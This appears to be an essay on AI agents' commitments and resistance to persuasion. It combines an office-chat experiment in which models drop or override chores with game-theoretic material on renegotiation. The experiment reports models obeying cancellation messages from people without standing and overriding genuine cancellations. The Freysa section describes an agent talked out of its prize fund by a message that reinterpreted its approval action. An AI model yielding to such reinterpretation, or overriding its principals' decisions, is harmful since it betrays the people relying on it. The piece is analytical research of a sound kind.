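The researchers used fifteen situations. In one, nobody cancels the chore. In most of the others, the assistant gets a message against doing the chore from the requester, a colleague the requester has named to decide, an ordinary colleague, the requester's manager or a bot. The message may be a direct order, a hint, a second-hand report that the requester has cancelled, or a claim that the chore has become impossible. In one situation, the requester cancels and a colleague then tells the assistant to go ahead after all.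 The researchers combined the situations with eight chores, three wordings, two lengths of delay, and the presence or absence of a company policy on cancelling, which makes 1,440 episodes for each of six models. They used two of the chores to tune the prompts, so the results cover the other six, or 1,080 episodes per model.

An assistant can make two opposite errors. In an unauthorised release, it drops the chore on the word of someone who lacks standing, without asking the requester. In an override, it does the chore even though the requester or the requester's delegate has released it. Both measures are needed to tell whether a model is tracking standing, because an assistant that never dropped anything would make no unauthorised releases, and one that always gave way would make no overrides.

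The one-paragraph policy allowed only the requester, or someone the requester had named, to cancel a request. Managers had no automatic authority over their staff's requests. If anyone else tried to cancel, the assistant had to check with the requester. The table gives each model's results without the policy and then with it.

| Model | Dropped though nobody cancelled | Override | Unauthorised release | Fully correct |
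|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% → 67% | 32% → 25% | 61% → 56% | 25% → 35% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% → 6% | 67% → 62% | 18% → 13% | 32% → 44% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% → 6% | 53% → 43% | 19% → 5% | 36% → 59% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% → 25% | 4% → 8% | 64% → 21% | 35% → 63% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% → 28% | 21% → 49% | 58% → 24% | 29% → 49% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% → 17% | 0% → 0% | 28% → 1% | 50% → 81% |

(Without a policy, no rule settles whether a manager may cancel, so the unauthorised releases include managers' orders and hints only in the figures with the policy. A fully correct run also has to tell the requester when a delegate's cancellation or a true report of impossibility has ended the promise.)

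The baseline for the other results is how often a model dropped a promise that nobody had cancelled. Llama dropped 64% of these promises and 61% after a message from someone without standing, so such messages made no visible difference and its failures are mostly forgetting. GPT-6.1 Sol's baseline of 17% comes entirely from one faulty chore, which requires the assistant to post an announcement but leaves out the text. Sol asked for the text, never received it and never posted. On the other five chores, it dropped nothing unless someone spoke against the chore, and its rate of unauthorised release was 27%. On those same five chores, Qwen3.8-27B's rate was 42 percentage points above its baseline.

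Smaller models tended to override cancellations. When the requester cancelled directly, Qwen3.5-9B typically replied that it understood, but in 69% of runs it still did the chore a few turns later when the notice arrived. Larger models kept track of the cancellation but obeyed almost anyone who gave a direct order. Size was not the only difference, because the two Qwen models also ran at different numerical precision and on different servers. But turning on step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect within a single model. It cut Gemma's override rate from 53% to 9% and raised its unauthorised releases, after subtracting the baseline, from 11% to 46%. Better memory seems to make a model more likely to follow whoever spoke last, unless it also has a rule about who may cancel.

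The sender's rank mattered when the message was ambiguous. Without the policy, Sol dropped the chore in 86% of runs after a hint from the manager and in 22% after a hint from an ordinary colleague. Sol checked with the requester in 89% of runs when a colleague reported that the requester had cancelled, but never when the manager reported it.

Nearly every model failed when a colleague tried to reverse a genuine release. Someone who lacks the standing to cancel a promise also lacks the standing to revive it, but five of the models did what the colleague said in 67% to 100% of runs, compared with 8% for Sol. With the policy, Sol's rate fell to zero and Qwen3.8-27B's fell from 72% to 11%, but Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma still obeyed the colleague in about 90% of runs.

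#### What a rule and a record each contribute

The policy greatly reduced unauthorised releases by the larger models. It did little to reduce override, and Luna's override rate more than doubled. The researchers then gave the models pieces of information separately. A note showing whom the assistant owed the chore to reduced unauthorised releases in most models but raised Gemma's override rate from 53% to 74%. Gemma acted on the note, which still listed the commitment to the requester as open after she had cancelled it. When the note also recorded releases, Gemma's override rate fell to 32% and Luna's to 3%.

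In practice nobody gives an agent a perfectly accurate note, so the researchers had five of the models keep their own ledger, leaving out Sol because it never overrode. Each model recorded every promise and every change to it, and saw the ledger again after each message. Without the policy, the ledger reduced override from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 53% to 4% for Gemma and from 21% to zero for Luna. Llama barely used what it had written. But the models also recorded false releases in 42% to 85% of the runs where someone without standing spoke, and unauthorised releases rose.

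The ledger and the policy worked best together. Luna was fully correct in 49% of runs with the policy alone and in 83% with both. The other four models gained between 4 and 10 points, and any one of those gains could be due to chance. Even with both, Qwen3.5-9B recorded 46% of the unauthorised cancellations as releases, so a small model may need more than a policy and a ledger.

These results probably overstate how well the models would do in a trade between strangers. The speakers were colleagues who had nothing to gain and made their case only once, and the workspace labelled every message with its sender's true name. A fraudster would impersonate the firm, so checking a sender's standing protects the firm only if the agent can tell who sent the message. In practice, that requires a verified account or a signed message.

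#### When the agent cannot be sure

An agent that doubts whether a cancellation is genuine should ask the party it owes. If it can't get an answer in time, it should compare the losses from the two possible errors. In the data-cleaning trade, stopping wrongly loses the firm data worth 10, while carrying on wrongly wastes computing worth 3. Let *r* be the probability that the cancellation is genuine. If both sides' losses count equally, carrying on is better when 10(1 − *r*) > 3*r*, which means *r* is below 10/13, or about 0.77. So the agent should have fairly strong evidence before it stops. The threshold would be lower if carrying on did damage, for example because the firm cancelled after learning that it had no right to hold the data.

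### Claims that the work is impossible or harmful

An agent should consider a factual claim even if the sender has no authority to release the agent from its promise. A rival's report that a file is corrupted, for example, may be as true as the same report from the firm. The report gives the agent a reason to check the file, and what it finds should determine whether the promise still binds it.

The models in the office experiment often skipped the check, and they handled true claims worst. When a colleague correctly reported that a chore had become impossible, no model was fully correct in more than 22% of runs, with or without the policy. Most either dropped the chore without checking or failed to tell the requester why. In half of its runs with a false claim and no policy, Sol checked the claim and still didn't do the chore, often after asking the person who made the claim to confirm it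 and getting no reply. The researchers point out that a real colleague would have answered, but a hostile one might stay silent, since that would be enough to stall the work. An agent should therefore normally keep working while it waits for an answer, unless the alleged harm would be hard to undo.

A true claim isn't always a good enough reason for an agent to stop doing what it promised. *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* (Owens, 2016) describes a promise as excluding certain considerations from the promiser's thinking. Suppose a woman has promised to go on holiday with a friend and then receives a more attractive invitation. If she is conscientious, she ignores the new invitation rather than weighing it against the promise. But the promise doesn't exclude everything, such as her health. If she is injured just before leaving, she should take that into account, and if the injury is serious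 enough to justify staying at home, the promise no longer binds her.

Owens then combines the two. The injury is real but too minor to justify staying at home by itself, and the other holiday is very attractive. Taking everything into account, she might do better to cancel, but she would wrong her friend, because the promise ruled out acting on the attractions of the other holiday. Someone who wants an agent to default can likewise pair a small true problem with a larger temptation. He might point out, correctly, that a few rows of the file are unreadable, and mention that another client is offering more for the same hour of computing. A reliable agent would ask whether the unreadable rows alone justify abandoning the job. They don't, so it would clean the rest and report the rows it couldn't read.

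An agent that stops work for a good reason may still owe the other party something. Owens agrees with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that a person can have an obligation to do something he ought not to do, for instance because keeping the promise would cause suffering. The other party still has its right in such a case. An agent that finds stolen medical records in the file should stop work and explain why, but if the firm didn't know the records were stolen, it has a fair claim to its 6 back.

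### Arguing that the promise does not apply

A sender can accept that the promise holds but dispute what it covers. Schelling called this casuistry. If a negotiator can show his opponent "that the latter is not committed, or that he has miscalculated his commitment", he may undo the commitment. In Schelling's example, the negotiator shows that a term in the opponent's position, such as "productivity" or "proportionate contributions", has several meanings. The opponent's supporters can then no longer tell whether he has kept his word, so his commitment has little force. Schelling noted that the opponent is worse off if someone refutes his commitment, even with a sound argument.

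Casuistry can also help someone who already wants to give way. A negotiator who concedes looks weak, and the other side may doubt his next commitment, so he needs an interpretation under which he never conceded. A shrewd opponent will provide one. An AI agent may also accept such an interpretation. If it is instructed both to be agreeable to the person writing and to keep its promises, an argument that the promise doesn't apply lets it do both.

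Schelling wrote in his essay that commitments usually have to rest on a principle to be convincing, because a number alone gives no reason to stop there. A union can hardly seem immovable at $2.07½ an hour, but it can stand firm on "cost-of-living increases" that come to the same amount. This creates an awkward trade-off, because an opponent can reinterpret the words of a principle. An agent that promises "no duplicate rows" leaves less room for argument than one that promises "clean data", although the firm may care about much more than duplicates.

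A reinterpretation succeeded in the Freysa contest, in which people paid to try to talk an AI agent out of its prize fund. Freysa's instructions prohibited it from handing over the money and included the line "This rule and system cannot change under any circumstances." The first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more, and 70% of the fees went into the fund. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that the agent paid out $47,316.05 in November 2024, on the 482nd attempt, after 195 people had played.

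One losing player posed as a security auditor. Another urged Freysa to adopt different goals, saying that by paying it would "transcend mere compliance" and serve a higher objective. The winning message reinterpreted the approval action, and Freysa took the action because it misread what it would do. The message did not need to persuade Freysa to abandon its rule.

One success after 481 failures, against a model from 2024, shows that a firmly worded rule doesn't protect an agent from mistaking what the rule covers. It can't establish which kind of message is the most dangerous. The contest also shows that further attempts can remain worthwhile after hundreds of failures. By the contest's formula, the 482nd message cost about $420, so with some $47,000 at stake, it was worth sending for anyone who thought it had more than a 0.9% chance of success.

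The wording of Freysa's rule may have contributed. Under the rule, the agent would fail if it decided to send the money, so whether the rule applied depended on what the agent thought it was deciding. Singh insisted that a commitment's condition should be a matter of fact, unless the parties deliberately make it about someone's state of mind. In his example, a commitment to make the sky green differs from a commitment to make it appear green to the creditor. A rule that the fund's balance must never fall would have left less to interpret, and a program could have enforced it without reading the conversation.

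Ordinary work can't always have conditions like that, and some reinterpretations are honest. The firm may write that by "cleaned" it meant that dates should follow one format. The promise means what both sides understood when the firm paid, and an agent that wrote this down at the time can check the firm's message against its record. If the record doesn't settle the question, the agent should ask the firm. The firm can release the agent from part of the promise by asking for less, but if it also wants the whole file translated, the two have to agree on new terms.

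### When the agent learns that it wants something else

An agent may also come to believe that it has been pursuing the wrong thing. A message might persuade it that another task matters more, or it might discover for itself that the promised work is more unpleasant or demanding than it had assumed. *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (Durfee and Singh, 2015) works out what an agent owes in this position. (This is Satinder Singh, not Munindar Singh, who wrote the 1999 account.) "Reward" is the technical term for a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent.

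Earlier formal work let an agent drop its part of a shared goal if it came to believe the goal was no longer worth pursuing. Durfee and Singh object that this would let an agent desert its partners whenever it noticed a slightly better use of its time, which would make its promise to help worthless.

Their example is a robot that can open a gate for a human user by flicking a switch. The switch is in a place where a crowd may gather, which would make the robot's visit costly. The robot doesn't know in advance whether the crowd will come, but it finds out on the way. In the simplest version the switch always works and the chance of a crowd is one half. The robot's total rewards are:

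| | Robot opens the gate | Robot turns aside to a safe place |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 1.01 | – |
| Crowd | −5.01 | −0.81 |

An open gate is worth 3 to the user. Suppose that the robot has promised to open it for certain, and then learns that the crowd has gathered. Turning aside would save it 4.2, which is more than the user would lose. Durfee and Singh nevertheless hold that the robot must go on and open the gate. What it has learned affects how much it likes the outcome, but it can still reach the switch as easily as it could when it promised. An agent in this situation can always keep its word by ignoring what it has learned about its rewards. (The user might accept a payment to let it off, but that would be a new agreement.)

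The robot could instead have promised at the start to open the gate with probability 0.5, intending to go to the switch only if there was no crowd. Its own average reward would then be 0.1, compared with −2 if it always opened the gate. If a half chance of an open gate is worth 1.5 to the user, their combined gain is 1.6 with the weaker promise and 1 with the stronger one. The user also knows that the gate may be closed and can plan a detour. So an agent that expects to change its mind can honestly allow for this, as long as it does so when it makes the promise. The other side can then refuse, as the data-cleaning firm would, because it needs a probability of at least 0.6.

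Promises also involve probabilities because actions can fail. In another version of the example, the switch works only 70% of the time, so the robot can't guarantee an open gate. Durfee and Singh therefore count a promise as kept if the agent follows a plan that, at the time of the promise, would have brought about the result with at least the promised probability. If the robot promised a 0.7 chance, goes to the switch and flicks it, it has acted in good faith even if the gate stays shut. This is a fair account of what an agent owes, but it is inconvenient for the counterparty, who sees a closed gate and can't tell whether the switch failed or the robot didn't try.

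On this view, an agent can still act on a new goal to some extent. Often several plans would meet the promised probability, and the agent may switch to whichever it now prefers. A data-cleaning agent that becomes convinced that saving energy matters can run the job overnight on a more efficient machine if the deadline allows. It can also turn down the next job of the same kind. This answers part of the worry that an agent closed to arguments about its goals could never correct a mistaken goal. If the mistake is that the work harms someone, the argument contains a factual claim that the agent can check.

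Durfee and Singh left open the corresponding problem for beliefs about how the world works. If the robot discovers that the switch is much less reliable than it thought, its original plan may no longer give the promised probability, and there may be no plan that does. Letting it change plans freely would make the promise meaningless, but holding it to a plan it now knows will fail seems pointless. This is why an agent can safely ignore a persuasive case for wanting something else but has to check a persuasive report that the file is corrupted.

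### A precise target

After making a promise, an agent should stop if someone entitled to release it does so, or if a fact it has checked would by itself justify stopping. No other message *m* should change the probability that it does the work, so π(work | *h*, *m*) should equal π(work | *h*). A factual claim may cause the agent to check it, but after that only the result should count. A brilliantly written false report of a corrupted file should have no more effect than a clumsy one.

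An agent's principal should be able to halt it, even though he has no standing to release it from its promise. An agent that refused its own principal's order to stop would be dangerous for reasons unrelated to trade. Such a halt is still a breach, so the agent or its principal should tell the firm at once, and the firm should get its money back. Because the principal may halt even an agent that meets the target, the firm has to include the chance of a halt in its estimate of *q* or ask for a deposit.

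A harder problem is that the agent has to decide which kind of message it is reading, and a sender who wants it to break its promise will disguise one kind as another. The sender can forge a release, present an appeal to new goals as an urgent fact, or argue that the promised work is already complete. Even an agent that follows the target perfectly for each kind of message can fail if someone misleads it about which kind it has received. Developers can reduce how much the agent has to judge from free text. If the firm can release the agent only through a button in its own account, a forged email has no effect, and if a program inspects the file, nobody's description of the file matters. Disputes about meaning are harder to remove this way because someone usually has to read the arguments to settle them.

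## Renegotiation and why a commitment its maker can rewrite does not bind

An agent may stop only for the right messages and still fail to commit the people behind it, if they can change what it is committed to. Economists studied this problem in the 1980s in contracts between firms. A firm can deter a rival by signing a contract that makes it costly to back down. But the parties to the contract can renegotiate it, meaning they agree to replace it, and a rival that expects this has no reason to be deterred. This result about renegotiation is the closest in economics to the claim that a persuadable agent cannot commit, and economists have worked out fairly precisely when it holds.

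### A threat that two signatures can cancel

Suppose a firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself, and a second firm is thinking of entering. If the second firm enters, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market at normal prices, or fight it with a price war.

| | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 10 | 0 |
| It enters and the incumbent accommodates | 5 | 2 |
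| It enters and the incumbent fights | 2 | −1 |

The incumbent wants the entrant to believe that it will fight. But once the entrant has entered, the incumbent earns 5 by accommodating and 2 by fighting, so it accommodates. The entrant expects this and enters.

The incumbent therefore signs a contract in advance that requires it to pay a third party, such as a bank, 4 if it accommodates an entrant. Accommodating would now leave it with 5 − 4 = 1, so it would rather fight and earn 2. An entrant that expects the contract to be enforced would lose 1 by entering, so it stays out. The incumbent keeps its 10 and never has to pay the bank. Any payment above 3 would have the same effect.

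Now suppose that the entrant comes in anyway. If the incumbent fights, it earns 2 and the bank gets nothing. If the two of them tear up the contract, the incumbent can accommodate and earn 5, which gives them 3 more to share. The incumbent might pay the bank 1.5 for its signature. The bank then has 1.5 instead of 0 and the incumbent has 3.5 instead of 2, so both agree. The entrant can work this out before it enters, and the contract doesn't deter it. The incumbent may even end up worse off than if it had signed nothing, since it would then have had 5. (A bank that foresaw all this might have paid for the contract at the start, which would make up the difference.)

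A bigger penalty doesn't make the commitment binding. If the penalty were 400 instead of 4, the bank would still get nothing from a price war and would still gain by accepting 1.5 to prevent one. The penalty only moves money between the two signatories. Together they have 5 if the incumbent accommodates and 2 if it fights, regardless of the penalty.

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain why this holds generally. A contract with a third party changes the outcome of a game only by making a player act against its own interests at some point, such as after entry. If the game reaches that point, the player and the third party can gain by rewriting the contract. So if nothing obstructs renegotiation, the only possible outcomes are subgame perfect ones, in which each player's plan is best for that player at every stage, including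 stages the players never expect to reach. The players could have reached these outcomes without a contract.

Other ways of committing oneself don't have this weakness. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, a paper on firms that use debt to commit themselves to aggressive competition, contrasts contracts with capital investment. If the incumbent had built a second factory that made a price war cheap, the money would be spent and the factory would still be there after entry. No agreement between the incumbent and its bank could change that.

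### The bet that the seller can buy off

Schelling had noticed the problem thirty years earlier in his house sale, where the seller can undo the buyer's bet by paying the third party a small sum, say $200, to cancel it. Unlike the incumbent in the entry game, who wants to escape its own contract, the buyer would much rather stay bound, but the seller can get him released without his consent. His commitment depends on the third party's willingness to hold him to it. Schelling says the bet moves the negotiation to different people, in the hope that they are harder to reach or less tempted to give way. He distinguishes a "transfer cost", which goes to someone who could agree to waive it, from a "real cost", which nobody can waive. If everyone concerned can join the negotiation, the price is as open to bargaining as it was before the bet.

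One remedy is to find a third party with its own reasons to refuse to renegotiate. Schelling imagined firms whose business was buying such claims and whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. Such a firm would turn down the seller's $200, because it would lose future customers if it gave way once. He thought motor insurers already did something similar. A private citizen who threatens to sue after an accident may well settle, but an insurance company has to carry out such threats more conspicuously to protect its reputation in later cases.

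### What can keep a contract in force

The entry game assumes that the incumbent and the bank know the same things, an assumption that much of the later research drops. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considered an incumbent that signs a contract with its workers to keep a rival out. The parties cannot bind themselves to refuse a later change that would benefit them both. If they have the same information, the contract does not deter the rival. If one side knows something that the other doesn't, they can't always agree to cut output after entry, so the firm may go on producing more than would suit them both. A rival that expects this excess output may stay out.

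#### A milder penalty can be stronger

Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information* contains an entry game that makes it easier to see how private information works. The entrant again gets 2 or −1. The incumbent's costs are either low or high, and only the incumbent finds out which. Suppose a low-cost incumbent earns 2 by fighting and 5 by accommodating, as before, while a high-cost one earns 0 by fighting and 5 by accommodating.

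If the contract makes the incumbent pay the bank 4 for accommodating, a low-cost incumbent fights, because it gets 2 from fighting and only 1 from accommodating. A high-cost incumbent accommodates, because it gets 1 after the payment and 0 from fighting. After entry, the low-cost incumbent would give the bank up to 3 to cancel the contract, but a high-cost incumbent would make the same offer to avoid paying 4. If the bank suspects that it is dealing with a high-cost incumbent, it refuses, and the low-cost incumbent has to fight. The entrant gains 2 if the incumbent accommodates and loses 1 if it fights, so if *p* is the probability that costs are low, the entrant expects 2(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 2 − 3*p*. If *p* is above two thirds, this is negative and the entrant stays out, even though everyone is free to renegotiate.

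A payment of 6 would be less effective because both kinds of incumbent would then fight, leaving the bank with nothing from either. The bank would therefore accept 1.5 from whichever one asked to renegotiate, and the threat to fight would no longer be credible. Gerratana and Koçkesen conclude that a credible contract has to let the incumbent accommodate when it has the most to gain from doing so. They suggest that a government that commits itself to low inflation may likewise need an exception for times of high unemployment.

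The argument proves only that such a commitment can survive. Whether it does depends on what the bank suspects about the incumbent's costs. Suppose that *p* is 0.7 and that the offer tells the bank nothing new about those costs. Keeping the contract is then worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to the bank on average, and a low-cost incumbent can easily pay more than that. A commitment passes Gerratana and Koçkesen's test as long as the bank could hold some belief that would justify a refusal.

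#### A third party that cannot see what happened

In their 2009 paper, Gerratana and Koçkesen examined a different obstacle, which is that the third party may not be able to see the rival's move. In one of their examples, a bargaining game, a proposer makes either a mean offer, which leaves the responder 1, or a generous one, which leaves her 3. If she refuses a mean offer, she gets nothing. Without a contract she would accept either, so the proposer makes the mean one.

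Suppose she signs a contract to pay a bank 1 if she accepts an offer and nothing if she refuses. Accepting a mean offer would now leave her with 0, the same as refusing, so she is willing to refuse. Accepting a generous offer would still leave her with 2. If the proposer makes the mean offer anyway, she would like the bank to settle for 0.5 so that she can accept. The bank would agree if it knew the offer was mean, because it would otherwise get nothing, but it sees only whether she accepts or refuses. If it believes the offer was generous, it expects her to accept and pay the full 1, so it turns her down. The proposer foresees that the contract will hold and makes the generous offer.

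Hiding a player's move from the bank doesn't always protect a contract from renegotiation. In another of their games, two people want to meet but prefer different places, and one chooses first. The second would like to commit herself to her favourite place whatever the first chooses. A contract that achieves this gives the bank the same amount in every case, so the bank doesn't need to know what the first person chose. It will accept any new contract that pays it a little more, and the commitment fails. Hiding the move therefore protects a contract only if the move affects how much the bank would get under it.

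Gerratana and Koçkesen describe two further cases from earlier research. In 1993, Bensaid and Gary-Bobo found that some renegotiable contracts still commit a player if the player cannot compensate the third party for giving up its claim. In 1995, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard studied rivals who publicly announce contracts with their representatives and may then secretly change them. Whether the announcement still has any value depends on how the rivals respond to each other, for instance on whether one firm's aggression makes the other more or less aggressive. *Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2015) treats private information more generally and finds that a player whose rival can see the contract gets the best outcome available from any plan that would survive renegotiation.

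#### Contracts that the rival cannot see

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that secret contracts are useless as commitments under two conditions, even if nobody renegotiates them, because a rival can't respond to a contract it never sees. Everyone must know that some contract solves all the ordinary problems between the person who gives the instructions and the representative who carries them out, and the two must have the same preferences about income and effort. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. Terms included only to motivate the representative or to share risk may then commit him as a side effect. For example, a rival who hasn't read a manager's contract may still know that managers in the industry get bonuses for sales, and so expect him to compete for customers harder than the owner would.

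### Contracts designed to withstand renegotiation

American courts generally refuse to enforce contract clauses that forbid any change, because they regard them as a limit on people's freedom to make contracts. In *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.* (1919), Judge Cardozo wrote, "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." The same is true of an AI agent's instructions. The Freysa agent's instructions included a line saying that its rule could not change under any circumstances, but anyone able to edit them could have deleted that line along with the rule.

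*Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026), which quotes Cardozo's remark, leaves the parties free to renegotiate but makes it unprofitable. It starts from a problem that Fudenberg and Tirole described in 1990. An employer wants a worker to work hard but sees only the result, which depends partly on luck. So he pays her more for a good result, which exposes her to a risk she dislikes. Once she has done the work, but before anyone knows the result, the risk no longer serves a purpose, and both would gain if he switched her to a fixed wage. But if she expects him to do that, she has no reason to work hard. Fudenberg and Tirole found that the employer could not make certain that she would work hard.

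Attar and colleagues add a step to the original contract. If the employer proposes new terms, the worker can report this privately to a program. The program tosses a fair coin and shows the result only to her. The toss makes her terms under the original contract either better or worse by the same amount. She then decides whether to accept the employer's offer.

Suppose the original contract is worth 10 to her and the coin changes this to 14 or 6. If he offers a fixed wage worth 10 to her, she accepts it when her terms have fallen to 6 and refuses it when they have risen to 14. She then gets 12 on average, and he pays for the improvement. He could instead offer slightly more than 6, which she would still accept after a bad toss, and her average would return to about 10. But after a good toss he would still owe her terms worth 14. Each extra unit of worth to her takes more money to provide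 than the last, so if the coin changes her terms by enough, this offer also costs him more than leaving the contract alone. He therefore proposes nothing, nobody tosses the coin, and she works hard.

The employer must not learn the result of the toss before he makes his offer, or he could adjust the offer to it. But a court or a program has to know the result to enforce the right payment. The program therefore reveals the result only if the original contract goes ahead. Attar and colleagues say that existing smart contracts can do this without a trusted intermediary, and provide working code. An earlier version, *Mediated Renegotiation* (2025), secured the necessary pause through the law of duress, which protects a person's chance to take advice before signing new terms.

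This improves on the view that renegotiation always weakens a contract, but it solves a problem between an employer and a worker, whereas the price-war threat is aimed at an outsider. The coin toss also works partly because the worker dislikes risk, while the incumbent and the bank may care only about their average profits. If so, the incumbent could offer the bank terms just good enough for it to accept after a bad toss. They would avoid the price war half of the time, and the incumbent would be 1.5 better off on average than if it left the contract alone. A contract that protects a threat against renegotiation would need some other deterrent.

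### A private line to the agent

Economists' results about representatives apply to AI agents more directly than their results about banks. In *Commitments with Third Parties*, Green (1992) asked whether someone can gain by bargaining through a representative under a contract that his opponent can see and that he can't revoke. Green found that he can gain only if he can't communicate further with his representative, or if the representative can't communicate with the opponent. If all three can keep talking, they will renegotiate after the contract is signed, and the person does no better than he would have done alone. The only exception Green allows is where the contract can leave the person or his representative worse off for winning a larger share.

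Suppose the incumbent lets an AI agent set its prices. It publishes the agent's instructions, which are to fight any entrant, and extensive tests convince everyone that no outsider can talk the agent out of them. The entrant enters anyway, because it expects the incumbent to privately tell the agent to share the market. The incumbent does so and earns 5 instead of 2, so the published instructions had no effect. An agent that resists persuasion by outsiders but follows private instructions from its principal is not committed against outsiders. It will do whatever its principal wants at the time, and outsiders can predict what that will be.

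The incumbent is in a weaker position here than it was with the bank. It had to give the bank something in return for signing, and a suspicious or badly informed bank might have refused. An AI agent usually has no stake in the outcome and asks for nothing in return for accepting new instructions. It also lacks the insurer's reason to stand firm, unless its developer or operator has a reputation that depends on the agent doing so.

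In Schelling's example of the board of directors, the commitment held because the board could not meet in time to change its buyer's instructions. In another of his examples, a messenger carries an offer with a time limit, and the sender has put the messenger too far away to reach before the offer expires. An AI agent's principal can normally reach it within seconds, often by editing text that the counterparty never sees. Publishing the instructions therefore achieves little without evidence that they will stay the same.

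The instructions can deter entry even if the incumbent has some chance of changing them. Let ρ be the entrant's estimate of the probability that the incumbent will manage to call off the price war. The entrant's average payoff from entering is then 2ρ − (1 − ρ), or 3ρ − 1. This is negative if ρ is below one third, so an agent that fights in three cases out of four would still keep the entrant out. If the incumbent can change the instructions whenever it likes, ρ is 1 and the entrant gains 2 by entering.

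A strict lock conflicts with the principal's need to be able to halt its agent, and the conflict is sharper for threats than for promises. Halting an agent that is fighting a price war ends the war, so the power to halt is enough to cancel the threat. Halting an agent that has promised to clean a firm's data leaves the firm without that data, but a refund and a deposit can make up for this. A principal that keeps the power to halt its agent can therefore still make useful promises through it, but it can't use the agent to make threats it wouldn't carry out itself. This limit seems acceptable in return for keeping control of the agent, since it mainly affects principals that want to make such threats.

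### How persuasion differs from renegotiation

A contract can be renegotiated only if everyone it binds consents. In the data-cleaning trade, the work costs the agent 3 and the cleaned data are worth 10 to the firm. After the firm has paid, the principal could ask it to release the agent, but the firm would want at least 10 to agree and the principal would save only 3. By the economists' test, the promise is therefore safe from renegotiation. But a message that persuades the agent not to do the work needs only the agent's agreement, and it saves the principal 3 while costing the firm 10.

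Renegotiation mainly endangers commitments that would be wasteful to carry out, such as a threat to start a price war. It doesn't endanger a promise to do work that is worth more than it costs. If the data-cleaning job unexpectedly turned out to cost 12, the principal could offer the firm 11 to cancel it, and both would be 1 better off than if the agent did the work. Persuasion can destroy valuable promises as easily as wasteful threats, and the office-chat experiment showed that this can happen even when nobody gains.

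One lesson from the bank's contract does carry over to promises: it matters who receives the penalty. Suppose the principal puts up a deposit of 4, which it loses if its agent defaults. Default saves it only 3, so the deposit seems large enough to deter default. But if the deposit would go to a bank, the principal can offer the bank 1.5 to waive its claim. The principal and the bank then each gain 1.5 from the default, and the firm loses the 6 it paid. If the deposit would go to the firm, the principal needs the firm's consent for a waiver, and the firm will give it only if it is no worse off. A counterparty should therefore be wary of a penalty that someone else can forgive.

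Lack of information protected the contracts in Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples because the bank stood to lose money and refused to renegotiate when it was unsure. An AI agent that can't check what it reads also lacks information, but it usually has nothing to lose, and its developers have trained it to be helpful. Its ignorance protects a commitment only if it refuses when in doubt. A developer could make the agent suspicious, much as the bank was, by training it to treat an unverified request to drop a promise as if it came from the person with the most to gain.

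Repeated attempts also matter more in persuasion than in renegotiation. In the model of the employer and the worker, any fixed number of chances to renegotiate has the same effect as one, because all the serious bargaining happens at the last chance. Attar and colleagues argue that their coin toss can also deter renegotiation when there is no last round. These results concern people who reason correctly, and who would therefore reject a bad offer however many times it was repeated. A language model, however, may refuse a message 99 times and then give in to a slightly different version.

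A developer could partly turn the problem of persuasion into one of renegotiation by giving the firm a veto. Once the firm has paid, software could lock the agent's instructions for the job and unlock them only if the firm and the principal both sign. The principal or an outsider would then need the firm's consent to rewrite the task, and the firm would agree only to changes that suited it. But the lock would not control what the agent does under the unchanged instructions. The agent would still read the files and messages that the job involves, and one of them might persuade it that the work was already finished.

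## What an agent gains and loses by being impossible to persuade

An agent's promises and demands are worth more if nobody can talk it out of them. If no argument will get a seller's agent to lower a high price, the buyer has to pay it or go without. Resistance to persuasion can therefore win an agent's principal a larger share in bargaining, as well as protect the people who rely on the agent. But nobody can argue such an agent out of a bad position either.

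### Obstinacy, absence and timing

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, thought that a clever negotiator has trouble seeming as obstinate as a man who really is obstinate. If a stranger threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, because a calm man looks as if he might reconsider. Obstinacy is also a defence against threats, which Schelling remarked often fail to control madmen and small children.

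A bargainer who cannot be reached can do as well as a stubborn one. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. Whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other side can only accept or refuse it. If the two bargain by letter, both may sign binding offers before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. But if one of them cannot receive letters and the other knows this, the other has to hold back, because no letter can deter the unreachable bargainer from committing himself.

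In many ordinary arrangements, a person who might face pressure gives up the power to yield to it. A truck carries a sign saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm or the lock. A bank vault has a time lock. A police officer with numbered tickets writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver, after which no plea or threat can make the ticket disappear.

Refusing to discuss a subject can also benefit an agent. In one of Schelling's examples, two projects each cost 3 to carry out, and each is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. If the parties treat the projects separately, A has no reason to carry out either, so B does both. A gains 4 and B gains 2. But if B can link them by threatening to abandon both unless A does one, A agrees and gains only 1, while B gains 5. A is therefore better off with a representative who has no authority to discuss the two together.

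Being unable to receive threats helps an agent only if the other side knows about it before committing itself. Schelling points out that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the sender can no longer withdraw the threat, because the threat is carried out and both sides lose. An operator is in the same position if he disconnects his AI agent's inbox after a ransom demand has started a timer on the attacker's server.

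### How much resistance stops the pleading

An agent can get these benefits without being impossible to persuade. Suppose an agent and another party have 10 to divide, and the agent demands 7. The other party can accept the remaining 3 or plead for an even split, which takes time and effort worth 0.2. The plea succeeds with probability *q*, in which case the other party gets 5. If it fails, the other party can still take the 3. Pleading therefore yields 3 + 2*q* − 0.2 on average, which is more than 3 only if *q* is above 0.1. When *q* is 0.1 or less, the other party accepts at once and the agent gets its 7.

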